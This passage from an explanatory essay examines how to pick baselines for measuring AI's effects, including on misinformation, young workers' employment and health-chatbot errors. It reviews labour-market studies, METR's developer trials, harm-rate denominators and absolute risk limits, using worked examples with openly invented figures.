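In both of the last two columns, a count of AI fakes would give 40 and cheap fakes would outnumber them by roughly seven to one, so only the totals differ. Measuring the total also avoids the problem of undetected AI, because a checker only has to decide whether a post is false, not how somebody made it.

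The sample would have to be drawn at random from views, not from the posts fact-checkers happened to notice. Comparing views with posts would also test the demand argument. If that argument is right, the number of false posts can rise sharply while the number of views barely changes. Records of who saw the posts would show whether the extra material reached new people or only partisans already looking for it.

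Reconstructing 2021 is the hard part, because platforms have since deleted many false posts. A sample of what is still online would understate how much false information there was then and overstate AI's effect. Researchers would need archives from the time or the platforms' own logs. They would also have to allow for changes in moderation rules and for the election calendar, perhaps by comparing languages in which convincing voice and video tools became available at different times. For fraud and sexual images, they would need different records, such as banks' figures for losses and surveys of victims, because view counts are a poor measure of the harm.

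## Jobs: less exposed workers, earlier technologies and a labour market without AI

Companies increasingly cite AI when they announce layoffs, but their stated reasons are weak evidence of what would have happened without it. Adding up these announcements is therefore an unreliable way to count the jobs AI destroys. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* points out that it is less embarrassing for a chief executive to blame AI for layoffs than to admit to having hired too many people after the pandemic. Other companies seem to be cutting staff to free up cash for AI investments, according to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. In those cases, AI leads to the layoffs even though software hasn't taken over the work.

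Layoff counts also miss jobs that employers never fill. If a firm used to hire 50 graduates a year and now hires 30, nobody has lost a job, but 20 graduates have to look elsewhere. The counts leave out firms that expand, too. In US Census Bureau data that SIEPR cites, only 5% of firms reported any effect of AI on their employment, and as many reported gains as losses.

### Comparing changes between groups

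Economists therefore look for workers whose experience can stand in for a labour market without AI. An occupation is exposed if current AI can do or assist with many of its tasks. Economists usually compare the change in employment in exposed occupations with the change in less exposed ones, a method called difference-in-differences. The numbers below are invented.

| Workers aged 22–25 | 2022 | 2026 | Change |
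|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (exposed) | 1,000 | 950 | −50 |
| Warehouses (less exposed) | 1,000 | 1,080 | +80 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −130 |

Compared with its own past, customer service has lost 50 jobs. Compared with warehouses, it is 130 jobs behind. The second figure is the effect of AI only if customer service would also have added 80 jobs without AI. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. Suppose that high interest rates would have limited customer service to 20 new jobs anyway. AI has then cost 70 jobs, and the other 60 come from a difference in trends that has nothing to do with AI:

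estimate = effect of AI + (exposed group's change without AI − comparison group's change without AI)

Researchers can check whether employment in the two groups followed the same trend before AI arrived, but something else may still affect one group at the same time as AI does. Researchers can also repeat the calculation for people whom AI should barely affect and subtract the result, a method that *Complex Diff-in-Diff Designs*, a textbook chapter, calls triple differences. If customer service workers over 40 also fell 60 jobs behind warehouse workers of the same age, the estimate for young workers would shrink from 130 lost jobs to 70. This correction works only if interest rates affect young and old workers equally.

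### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most discussed study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), compares young workers in jobs more exposed to AI with older workers and with young workers in less exposed jobs. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure and uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had 3.5 to 5 million employees.

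Between November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, so there was no sign of widespread job loss.

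The gap came from reduced hiring. Young workers in the most exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them, so a count of layoffs would not have shown the change.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. To test other explanations, they compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth and adjusted for other differences between the jobs. This analysis uses firms they could follow from 2018. The intervals below are based on the standard errors they report.

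| Adjustment | Gap for ages 22–25, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, but it is unclear whether researchers should make that adjustment. Workers in exposed jobs tend to be graduates. If the market for graduates has weakened for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the adjusted figure is better. If AI is instead replacing the kind of knowledge that degrees teach, the adjustment removes part of the effect being studied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

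Their best evidence that AI played a role comes from records of how people use Claude. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly have Claude do tasks for them, and did not fall in the same way where people mainly use Claude to help with their own work. Interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce that pattern.

### Do government data agree?

The study's sample, drawn from ADP's clients, overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points (95% interval −5.5 to +1.1) in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed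 how it weights the survey. Some young people may also have found jobs at firms outside the ADP sample. Applying the 19% figure to the whole country would therefore be a mistake.

Official employment records do show a fall. Tucker (2026), in the Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired*, compared combinations of industry and state instead of occupations. In the most exposed fifth, adjusted employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's launch, while employment in less exposed industries stayed stable. The pattern appeared in most sectors. Atkinson and Yamco (2026), writing for the Dallas Fed in *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, used a public household survey and also found a link between exposure and falling employment, but only among younger workers. They concluded that AI had at most a slight effect on total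 unemployment.

Another Census Bureau paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), groups people by what they studied. It reports that initial employment of the most exposed new graduates fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Grouping people by degree avoids a problem in studies of occupations, which count a computer science graduate who ends up working in a café as a less exposed worker rather than an exposed graduate.

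### When to start the clock

Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, so the measured change in employment depends heavily on the starting date. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that, relative to the least exposed young workers, employment of the most exposed rose by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30 points.

| Starting point | Change in the gap by June 2026 |
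|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | About −17 points |
| Mid-2020, the pandemic peak | About −30 points |
| November 2022, ChatGPT's launch | About −18 points |

Anyone who starts the comparison in mid-2020 will count the end of a hiring boom as harm from AI. Starting before the pandemic or in November 2022 gives almost the same answer, because by November 2022 exposed workers had fallen back to roughly their pre-pandemic position. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the decline were only a return to normal, it would have stopped there, but it continued for more than three years. This is a good argument that the end of the hiring boom doesn't fully explain the decline, but it doesn't rule out other lasting changes that began before ChatGPT.

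Rising interest rates are the main rival explanation. The US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's launch. According to the Brookings review, Iscenko and Curto Millet found that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before the launch, and Frank and colleagues found similar results. Early chatbots were also limited, so it would be surprising if employers had cut hiring because of them within weeks of the launch.

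Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that interest rates do not explain well why entry-level hiring in particular fell so much. They add in their August paper that exposed jobs tend to be less sensitive to interest rates than construction and similar work, and that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. But their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office jobs. In a separate analysis, Tucker attributes up to a quarter of young workers' relative decline to monetary policy.

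According to SIEPR, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added further controls in an earlier version of their paper, the decline among entry-level workers became notable only in 2024. By then, AI was much better and many more firms were using it. The most plausible reading may be that other causes explain most of the fall around 2022 and AI explains some of the later widening of the gap.

The dispute over remote work is harder to settle. Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and employment weakens considerably once they account for working from home, perhaps because managers find it harder to train beginners remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with ADP data and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were young. Lambert and Schindler had instead used online professional profiles and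 job advertisements, and the two teams defined junior workers differently.

### Other exposure measures and other age groups

Researchers can rate exposure by judging which tasks AI could do or by recording what people use it for, and the two methods often rank occupations differently. Clerical jobs rank high on potential exposure but low on current use. The choice of method made little difference to the result for young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five alternative measures, and employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 10% to 13% on all five.

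The age group and the outcome measured matter more. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written for the investment firm Apollo, used Claude usage records to compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found no detectable effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations. By contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found lower employment among young workers but little difference in base pay. A study that pools all ages can easily miss what happens to 22- to 25-year-olds, who make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. Base pay also leaves out bonuses and shares, so neither study settles what has happened to pay.

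Unemployment figures look even more reassuring. SIEPR reports that since 2022 unemployment has risen slightly less among workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations (0.77 percentage points) than among those in the least exposed fifth (0.85 points). But this comparison groups unemployed people by their previous occupation, so it leaves out graduates who have never found a first job, the people whom a hiring freeze hurts most.

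### Firms and workers that use AI, compared with those that don't

The comparisons so far rely on which jobs AI could affect, or on how people in general use it. Comparing people who use AI with similar people who don't is more direct. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) did this in Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024 they surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, teaching and customer support. They linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours up to December 2024.

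Chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than comparable non-users whose employers did not, but the whole difference already existed before ChatGPT. When Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes since November 2022, the effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the confidence intervals ruled out average effects larger than 2%. Even daily users and people who reported saving more than an hour a day had no detectable gain. The comparison did show that chatbot users were more likely to have moved into a new occupation.

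Young workers' employment in exposed occupations has fallen in Denmark too, but it did not fall more in workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than in other workplaces. This is the most direct evidence against AI as the cause of the fall, at least up to the end of 2024.

There are three reasons to be cautious about this result. Firms that expect AI to take over entry-level work may stop hiring before they adopt it, so a comparison of adopters with non-adopters would show no effect. About 41% of workers whose employers took no initiative had still used chatbots at work, and as in the misuse trials, AI use in the comparison group makes the measured effect too small. The data also end 18 months before those of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that the gap had grown in the meantime.

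Some American evidence points the other way. SIEPR cites a study in which firms that bought AI tools increased their employment by 10% over the next two years. AI may have caused that growth, but firms that are already growing may also be more likely to buy AI.

### When AI affects the comparison group

Difference-in-differences assumes that AI does not affect the comparison group. This is often wrong, because workers move between jobs and customers move between firms. If AI eliminates 100 exposed jobs, the estimate also depends on what happens to workers in the comparison group.

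| What happens in less exposed jobs | Exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs | True total | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −100 | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| They absorb 60 of the people affected | −100 | +60 | −40 | −160 |
| They shrink because people have less to spend | −100 | −40 | −140 | −60 |

In the second row, the economy has lost 40 jobs but the estimate is four times as large. The 19% gap could be overstated in the same way, since it would widen if young people who couldn't find office jobs went to work in warehouses or care homes instead. In the third row, the estimate is too small because AI has also harmed the comparison group.

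Spillovers can also make AI look good for jobs. If a firm that adopts AI takes customers from a rival, it might hire 50 people while the rival loses 50. Total employment has not changed, but comparing the two firms would suggest that AI created 100 jobs.

Humlum and Vestergaard call the unmeasured effect on non-adopters the "missing intercept" and give several reasons to think it is small in Denmark. The 11 occupations they studied accounted for about 20% of all hours and earnings both before and after chatbots arrived. Almost all non-users said that AI had not affected their earnings. Their economic model also implies that adopters can affect other firms and workers only if the adopters' own employment or pay changes, and neither did. These are good reasons to doubt a large effect on workers as a whole, but they are less convincing for beginners, because a shift in hiring from young to experienced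 workers could leave an occupation's share of total hours unchanged.

### AI against computers and the internet

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, used earlier technologies as its baseline. It measured how quickly the share of workers in each occupation changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, and compared this with similar periods after computers and the internet came into commercial use, starting in 1984 and 1996.

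Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, written by members of the research team, reports that the mix of jobs has changed only marginally faster than in those earlier periods, and that the faster change began before ChatGPT. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure had also stayed steady. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a later analysis, in October 2026, still found no clear effect on employment.

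This comparison suits the question of whether AI has already disrupted the labour market on an unusual scale. It is much less suitable for estimating AI's effect, because recessions, the pandemic and other events also change the occupational mix. The Yale researchers say their method would detect widespread disruption but could miss a small, contained one, so their result is compatible with a large fall in hiring among 22- to 25-year-olds.

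The choice of earlier period matters too. The Brookings review notes that occupations changed faster between 2019 and 2024 than in several earlier decades, but more slowly than in the 1910s, 1940s or 1950s, when large numbers of people left farming. Computers took decades to transform office work, so even if AI has changed jobs about as fast as computers did in their first three years, that is little evidence of its eventual effect.

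### Forecasts need a scenario without AI

Researchers studying the past can use less exposed workers to estimate what would have happened without AI. Forecasters can't observe future outcomes for either group, so they have to describe a labour market without AI explicitly.

Humlum and Vestergaard cite two forecasts to show how widely experts disagree. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu predicted that, over ten years, AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points to annual growth in total factor productivity (how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital).

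Acemoglu's figure is an addition to the growth that would have happened without AI. Amodei's unemployment figure is a total, so it doesn't show how much AI would contribute. At 10% unemployment, AI would account for 6 percentage points if the rate would otherwise have been 4%, but only 2 if a recession would have raised it to 8%.

"Half of jobs" is also ambiguous. Suppose there are 10 million entry-level office jobs today and there would be 12 million in 2030 without AI. If there are actually 6 million in 2030, that is 40% fewer than today but 50% fewer than there would have been without AI. For people to be able to check a forecast later, forecasters should therefore state what they assume about population, growth and interest rates, and whether "without AI" means that today's models disappear or only that they stop improving.

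### Trials of software developers

Randomised trials avoid most of these problems, because researchers decide who gets AI. The best-known recent example is METR's 2025 trial of experienced software developers (summary reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI for.

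The developers took about 20% longer with AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39% longer, according to the blog post *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn’t moved*. The baseline was demanding because the developers already knew their projects very well and could learn little about the code from AI. The tools also dated from early 2025, so the result doesn't show how current models perform.

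METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had taken part before (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for new recruits (15% less to 9% more). But it considers these results unreliable, mainly because more and more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason.

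This probably makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a group of developers has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for 50 of them and doesn't affect the rest. The average saving is 25%. If the developers keep 40 of the tasks AI helps with out of the trial, the average saving on the remaining 60 is only about 8%. METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. But in a statement quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, it calls its own data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the increase.

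As more people come to depend on AI, more are likely to refuse trials in which they might have to work without it. Fewer would refuse a trial whose baseline already included AI, such as an older model, but that trial would measure only the benefit of upgrading.

### From productivity to jobs

Even a perfect productivity trial would not show how many people employers will hire, because it measures output per worker, and hiring also depends on how much output people want to buy. In a study that SIEPR describes, an AI assistant raised the productivity of call centre workers by 15%. At that rate, 100 people with the assistant could handle the calls that once took 115, so a call centre with 115 workers would have 15 jobs at risk. But if cheaper service led customers to ask for 15% more help, the call centre would still need all 115 workers, and if they asked for 30% more, it would need 130.

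The effect on novices' jobs is even less predictable. In the same call centre, novices resolved about 30% more problems per hour with AI, while the most skilled workers did not improve. An employer could hire more novices because they perform better for the same pay, or fewer because its current novices can do more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a notable fall in young workers' employment in customer service, among other occupations, so the group that gains most in a trial can still lose jobs.

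Workers may also spend the time they save on other tasks at work, as 85% of chatbot users in the Danish survey said they did. Some also had new tasks, such as checking AI's output. In this way, AI could take over many tasks without taking over whole jobs, which Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) describes as likely. A model's score against human experts is even weaker evidence about employment, because it covers only the tasks in the test.

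METR's 2025 result doesn't show that AI protected programmers' jobs either. A company needs more developers to produce the same software if AI slows them down, but managers decide how many to hire before they know how much AI will help. A manager who expects large gains may stop recruiting even if a trial would have found none.

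## Justifying and reporting a baseline

Economists who study AI and jobs carefully defend their comparison groups, because critics attack those first. People who write about other AI harms often mention a baseline only in passing, and no standard for choosing one covers every kind of harm. The eight steps below are a proposal, though most come from existing practice in environmental regulation, medicine and road safety.

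| Step | Sign that someone skipped it |
|---|---|
| 1. State the decision | The finding is that AI "is harmful" or "is safe", and no choice depends on it |
| 2. Name the comparator and date it | "Existing tools", with no tool or year |
| 3. Show that it is a real alternative for the people concerned | An ideal doctor that few of them could see |
| 4. Use the same unit, boundary and quality of measurement on both sides | Errors per message on one side and per phone call on the other |
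| 5. Report absolute levels beside differences | "A third fewer errors", without either error rate |
| 6. Try another plausible baseline and say whether the conclusion survives | One comparison, which happens to suit the author |
| 7. Fix the choice before seeing the results | No dated plan, or a main comparison that differs from the plan |
| 8. Say when to revise it | A figure from 2024 still in use, with no review date |

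### One chatbot in two regions

Suppose a health service is deciding whether to put a chatbot on its website. A serious error means that someone with a health question does something dangerous, such as staying at home during a heart attack. In this invented example, for every 1,000 questions, people make 20 serious errors with the chatbot, 30 with web search, 8 with a nurse line and 25 with no advice.

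The chatbot is safer than web search and more dangerous than a nurse, but these comparisons don't settle whether the service should add it. The service needs to know what its own users would do without the chatbot, and the answer may differ between regions.

| Without the chatbot | Errors per 1,000 questions | Share in region A | Share in region B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 30 | 50% | 30% |
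| Nurse line | 8 | 20% | 50% |
| No advice | 25 | 30% | 20% |
| **Baseline** | | **24.1** | **18.0** |
| **Change with the chatbot** | | **−4.1** | **+2.0** |

The baseline for region A is 0.5 × 30 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.3 × 25 = 24.1, so the chatbot prevents about 4 serious errors per 1,000 questions. In region B, the same chatbot causes 2 extra per 1,000. With these error rates and roughly this balance between searching and getting no advice, the chatbot causes more serious errors than it prevents when more than about 40% of questions would otherwise have gone to a nurse. The service therefore only needs a survey accurate enough to show whether each region is above or below 40%.

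The survey also has to account for expected changes. In its guidelines for economic analyses, the US Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA (2024), defines a baseline as the best available forecast of what would happen without the proposed regulation. This differs from conditions before the regulation. If the nurse line will hire more staff next spring whatever happens, the baseline should include them. US regulators have long worked this way. GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) notes that both the 2003 version of the White House's instructions to agencies and a proposed 2023 revision encourage a "no-action" baseline, which is a forecast of the world without the rule.

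### What people would really have done

Some evidence on the alternatives to health chatbots already exists. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 American adults from late 2025. Among people who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 59% used it for research before seeing a doctor. For them, AI mostly supplemented a doctor. Some said they used it because they could not access a provider (16%) or could not pay for a visit (14%). The share citing cost was 32% in households earning less than $24,000 a year and 2% in those earning $180,000 or more, a difference that a single national baseline would hide.

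The survey also asked about displacement directly. In West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, 14% of recent users said that information they got from AI led them not to see a provider they "otherwise would have seen." This is a good question to copy, although it relies on people knowing what they would have done, and it doesn't show whether they needed the visit.

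A harder problem is that people choose their source of advice partly according to how ill they feel. If the nurse line gets the frightening symptoms and web search gets the sore throats, the error rates of 8 and 30 come from different questions and aren't comparable. The baseline would then be wrong even if the survey had measured the shares exactly. Testing every option on the same set of questions would fix this.

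### The same measurement on both sides

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, did this with 1,298 people in Britain. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

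The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on their own, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. These people often left out important symptoms and did not always pick the right suggestion from those the model offered. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models, and the two groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do.

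A health service would therefore greatly overrate the chatbot if it scored the chatbot's written answers but scored the nurse line by what callers did afterwards. The models date from 2024, and newer ones probably answer better, but only another trial with people could show whether people now benefit more from using them.

Road safety researchers have thought about this step more than most other researchers. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses California's records of "disengagements", when a self-driving car under test hands control back to a human. Companies chose their own streets and testing strategies, so a company that tested in harder conditions could have more disengagements even if its car was better. California said that the reports were not direct comparisons between companies.

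Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators write an "evaluation contract" before using operational data to compare systems. It would state the capability, the outcome, the exposure, the conditions of use, how the data were generated and the comparator. For crash studies, they point to the RAVE checklist, under which researchers should match crash definitions and mileage and account for geography and road type. The health service could easily adapt both.

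### The denominator problem

A harm rate is the number of harms divided by the number of opportunities for harm. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that nobody can interpret the first number without the second. If reported AI harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, people may have become better at noticing and reporting failures, or AI use may have doubled.

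Choosing a different denominator can also change a finding. Suppose the 1,000 questions come from 200 users, take 4,000 messages to answer and lead to 500 decisions, such as taking a medicine or going to hospital. The chatbot's 20 serious errors then amount to 2 per 100 questions, 10 per 100 users, 0.5 per 100 messages or 4 per 100 decisions.

| Denominator | Number | Serious errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
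| Messages | 4,000 | 5 |
| Questions | 1,000 | 20 |
| Decisions | 500 | 40 |
| Users | 200 | 100 |

The chatbot's developer could advertise 5 errors per 1,000 messages and compare this with the nurse line's 8 per 1,000 calls. If each call deals with one question, the chatbot would look safer than a nurse, although its users make two and a half times as many serious errors per question. The developer could even lower the chatbot's error rate per message, without preventing any errors, by making it use more messages to answer each question. For the health service, the question is the best unit because every option starts with a question, including getting no advice.

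OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates harm-related rates both per user and per message. About 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% and 0.03%. Both denominators are legitimate, but the per-user rate is five to seven times as high. The suicide figures, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, count different things, because the first covers explicit signs of planning or intent and the second also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

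The same finding can be reported as a count. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, the plan for a review of how chatbot trials choose their comparators, gives OpenAI's suicide figure as 1.2 million users a week. That number is useful for deciding how many crisis counsellors to fund. But neither 1.2 million nor 0.15% measures how much distress ChatGPT causes, because some people in any large population are suicidal in a given week. To estimate that, researchers would need the rate among similar people who don't use ChatGPT.

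Santoro finds the same difficulty in hospitals, where the denominator could be all outputs of an AI model, all clinical decisions that AI informed, or all patient encounters in which AI was running. One hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so harms per output would look tiny. He thinks hospitals could count AI-informed decisions if their records flagged them, but most don't. Even then, the rate of harm per AI-informed decision would not show that AI caused the harm, because that requires a comparison with care without AI.

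Many harms have no good denominator. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that data on use are missing or private for most types of AI harm. It adds that incident databases, which collect news reports, give only a lower bound on harm. Researchers therefore use stand-ins. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* estimates the spread of deepfake software from the number of people who bookmarked it on GitHub, a site for sharing code, though many of them may never have made a deepfake. The method also corrects for late reports, which would otherwise make recent months look safer than they were.

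An imprecise denominator can still support a rough conclusion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compared an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use and found that use was rising substantially faster. This suggests that incidents per use are falling, though the total number of incidents may still be growing. Quoting a precise rate from the incident index would be unwise because it mixes actual harms with lawsuits and misuse that companies blocked.

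Checking the denominator sometimes exposes a problem in a published figure. Raynes and Maese project that 14 million American adults skipped a visit because of AI. If that is 14% of recent users, there are about 100 million recent users, well over a third of all adults. Yet they also report that only a quarter of adults have used AI for health information, and 14% of that group would be about 9 million people. Anyone quoting the larger number should first check which group it refers to.

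### When people ask more questions

A chatbot is free and available at all hours, so people will probably ask it questions they would never have asked a nurse. Suppose they ask 300 extra questions for every 1,000 existing ones, and the chatbot's rate of serious errors stays at 20 per 1,000. It then makes 26 serious errors in total. Whether that is an improvement depends on what people would have done about the extra questions without the chatbot.

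| Region | The 300 extra questions, without the chatbot | Errors without the chatbot | Errors with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Never come up, and no harm follows | 24.1 | 26 | +1.9 |
| A | Real problems that people handle without advice | 31.6 | 26 | −5.6 |
| B | Never come up, and no harm follows | 18.0 | 26 | +8.0 |
| B | Real problems that people handle without advice | 25.5 | 26 | +0.5 |

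The first row is the most awkward for the health service because the error rate per question has fallen from 24.1 to 20, but the total number of serious errors has risen. This can happen when someone who would have forgotten a harmless twinge asks the chatbot about it and, for example, stops taking a medicine she needs. In region A, 205 questions that people would not otherwise have asked would cancel the whole benefit.

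In the second row, people would have ignored a real symptom at the "no advice" rate of 25 errors per 1,000, so each extra question does some good. The service could find out which row is closer to the truth by asking a sample of users what prompted their question and having a doctor judge whether it needed an answer.

### Levels, second baselines and dates

"Four fewer errors per 1,000" could mean a fall from 24 to 20 or from 5 to 1, and a patient would feel very differently about the two. For a similar reason, researchers following the reporting standard for medical trials should give ratios as well as differences. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, AI made no significant difference to people's choice of action, but a reader who learned only this result would not know that just 43% of all responses were right.

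Reporting levels also guards against chains of comparisons that go in a circle, as in the example of the three options for tuberculosis patients. When Sawant and Stensrud score the outcomes from 1 for death to 6 for a full cure without side effects, all three options average 3.5. Listing the averages together would have shown this tie, which the pairwise comparisons hid.

Reporting a second baseline helps check the data and makes it harder for an author to pick only the comparison that favors their view. Someone who wants the chatbot to look good can compare it only with web search and report 10 fewer errors per 1,000 questions, while an opponent can compare it only with the nurse line and report 12 more. EPA considers one well-defined baseline usually enough, but recommends several when nobody can identify a single reasonable description of the world without the policy. It used several in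 2019 when repealing a rule defining which waters federal law protects, because it didn't know which states would keep the old standard on their own.

EPA also warns against using too many baselines, and against combining results from different ones. The health service would make the second mistake if it claimed both 10 fewer errors than with web search and savings on nurses' salaries. The errors fall only if people would otherwise have searched the web, and the salaries are saved only if they would otherwise have called a nurse.

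Registering the comparison in advance, as is normal in medicine, makes it harder to pick a flattering one later. Bean and colleagues registered their design and analysis plan, then reported that they had added the tests of models alone after registering and had changed their rule for ending data collection because of a technical fault. A plan can change for good reasons, and readers can judge those reasons if they know about the change.

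The last step is to set a review date and name the events that would bring it forward, such as a new version of the chatbot or cuts to the nurse line. OpenAI warned that its future estimates of distress might not be comparable with its first ones because its methods would change. The simplest protection is to calculate the estimate with both the old and new methods for at least one period. Keeping the original baseline beside the updated one also makes it easier to notice a slow increase in total harm, the main danger of moving baselines in companies' safety policies.

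### What a reader should be told

With all eight steps done, the health service in region A could publish something like this:

> We compared adding the chatbot in 2027 with not adding it. Our October 2026 survey suggests that, without it, half of our users' questions would go to web search, a fifth to the nurse line and the rest to nobody. On those questions, we expect the chatbot to reduce serious errors from 24 to 20 per 1,000. People may also ask more questions, and if they ask 300 more for every 1,000, the total could be anywhere from 6 errors lower to 2 higher. The chatbot would increase errors in places where more than about 40% of questions would otherwise go to a nurse. If you can call the nurse line, it is safer than the chatbot. We chose these comparisons before our trial began and will repeat the survey in October 2027.

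"Chatbot cuts serious errors by 17%" is shorter than the notice and is also true of the existing questions. But it might lead a reader in region B to stop calling the nurse, whereas she could tell from the notice that the finding doesn't apply there.

### Does comparison excuse harm?

Critics of comparative reasoning reasonably worry that "better than the alternative" soon becomes "acceptable". If people in region A ask the chatbot a million questions a year, they will make 20,000 serious errors. The people who make them are no better off because web search would have hurt somebody else. Tappin, who wants more attention to counterfactuals, agrees that a poor alternative "doesn't exonerate chatbots" and thinks we should want them to be more truthful than the average political advertisement.

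The chatbot also makes some people worse off, which the average doesn't show. Of every 1,000 questions in region A, 200 would have gone to a nurse and led to 1.6 serious errors. With the chatbot, the same 200 lead to 4. Serious errors fall overall only because the other 800 questions lead to fewer of them. The service should say this and report the first group's results separately.

This objection doesn't show that the service should reject the chatbot, because without it people would make about 24,100 serious errors on the same million questions. The service should use the comparison to decide whether to add the chatbot, and the absolute number of errors is a reason to keep improving it afterwards.

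### Is the present a fair standard?

Present conditions may be bad because somebody neglected them, and this makes a chatbot compared against them look better. Suppose the health service closes its nurse line before running the comparison, and the callers divide between web search and no advice in the same proportions as everyone else. The baseline in region A rises from 24.1 to about 28.1 errors per 1,000, and the chatbot now appears to prevent 8 errors per 1,000 instead of 4, only because the closure made patients less safe.

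The service may also have a better option, which is to add the chatbot but send everyone who would have called a nurse to the nurse line. Errors would then fall to 17.6 per 1,000. Whether the service did its job well should be judged against this option, just as a developer should be judged against a safer version of its product.

The objection is weaker when nobody could provide the better alternative. If a nurse answered every question, the rate would be 8, but in region A the nurse line would have to handle five times as many questions. Comparing the chatbot with that ideal is useful in arguing for hiring nurses, but it doesn't predict what will happen next year if the service has no money to hire them.

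EPA normally assumes in its baselines that companies fully comply with existing rules, even when some do not. An analyst of AI harms could likewise assume that competing products obey the law, and then report separately what happens if they don't.

### The case for absolute limits

For some harms, a comparison is the wrong test. A company should not be able to defend a system that makes sexual images of children by showing that a rival's system makes more. A comparison is also the wrong test for catastrophic risks, because several systems could each add a little risk and together create a total that nobody would accept.

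Older industries set limits that don't depend on what competitors do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable", and one below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". Operators have to reduce risks between those two levels as far as is reasonably practicable. This still requires a comparison, because an operator has to consider which safer designs it could have used.

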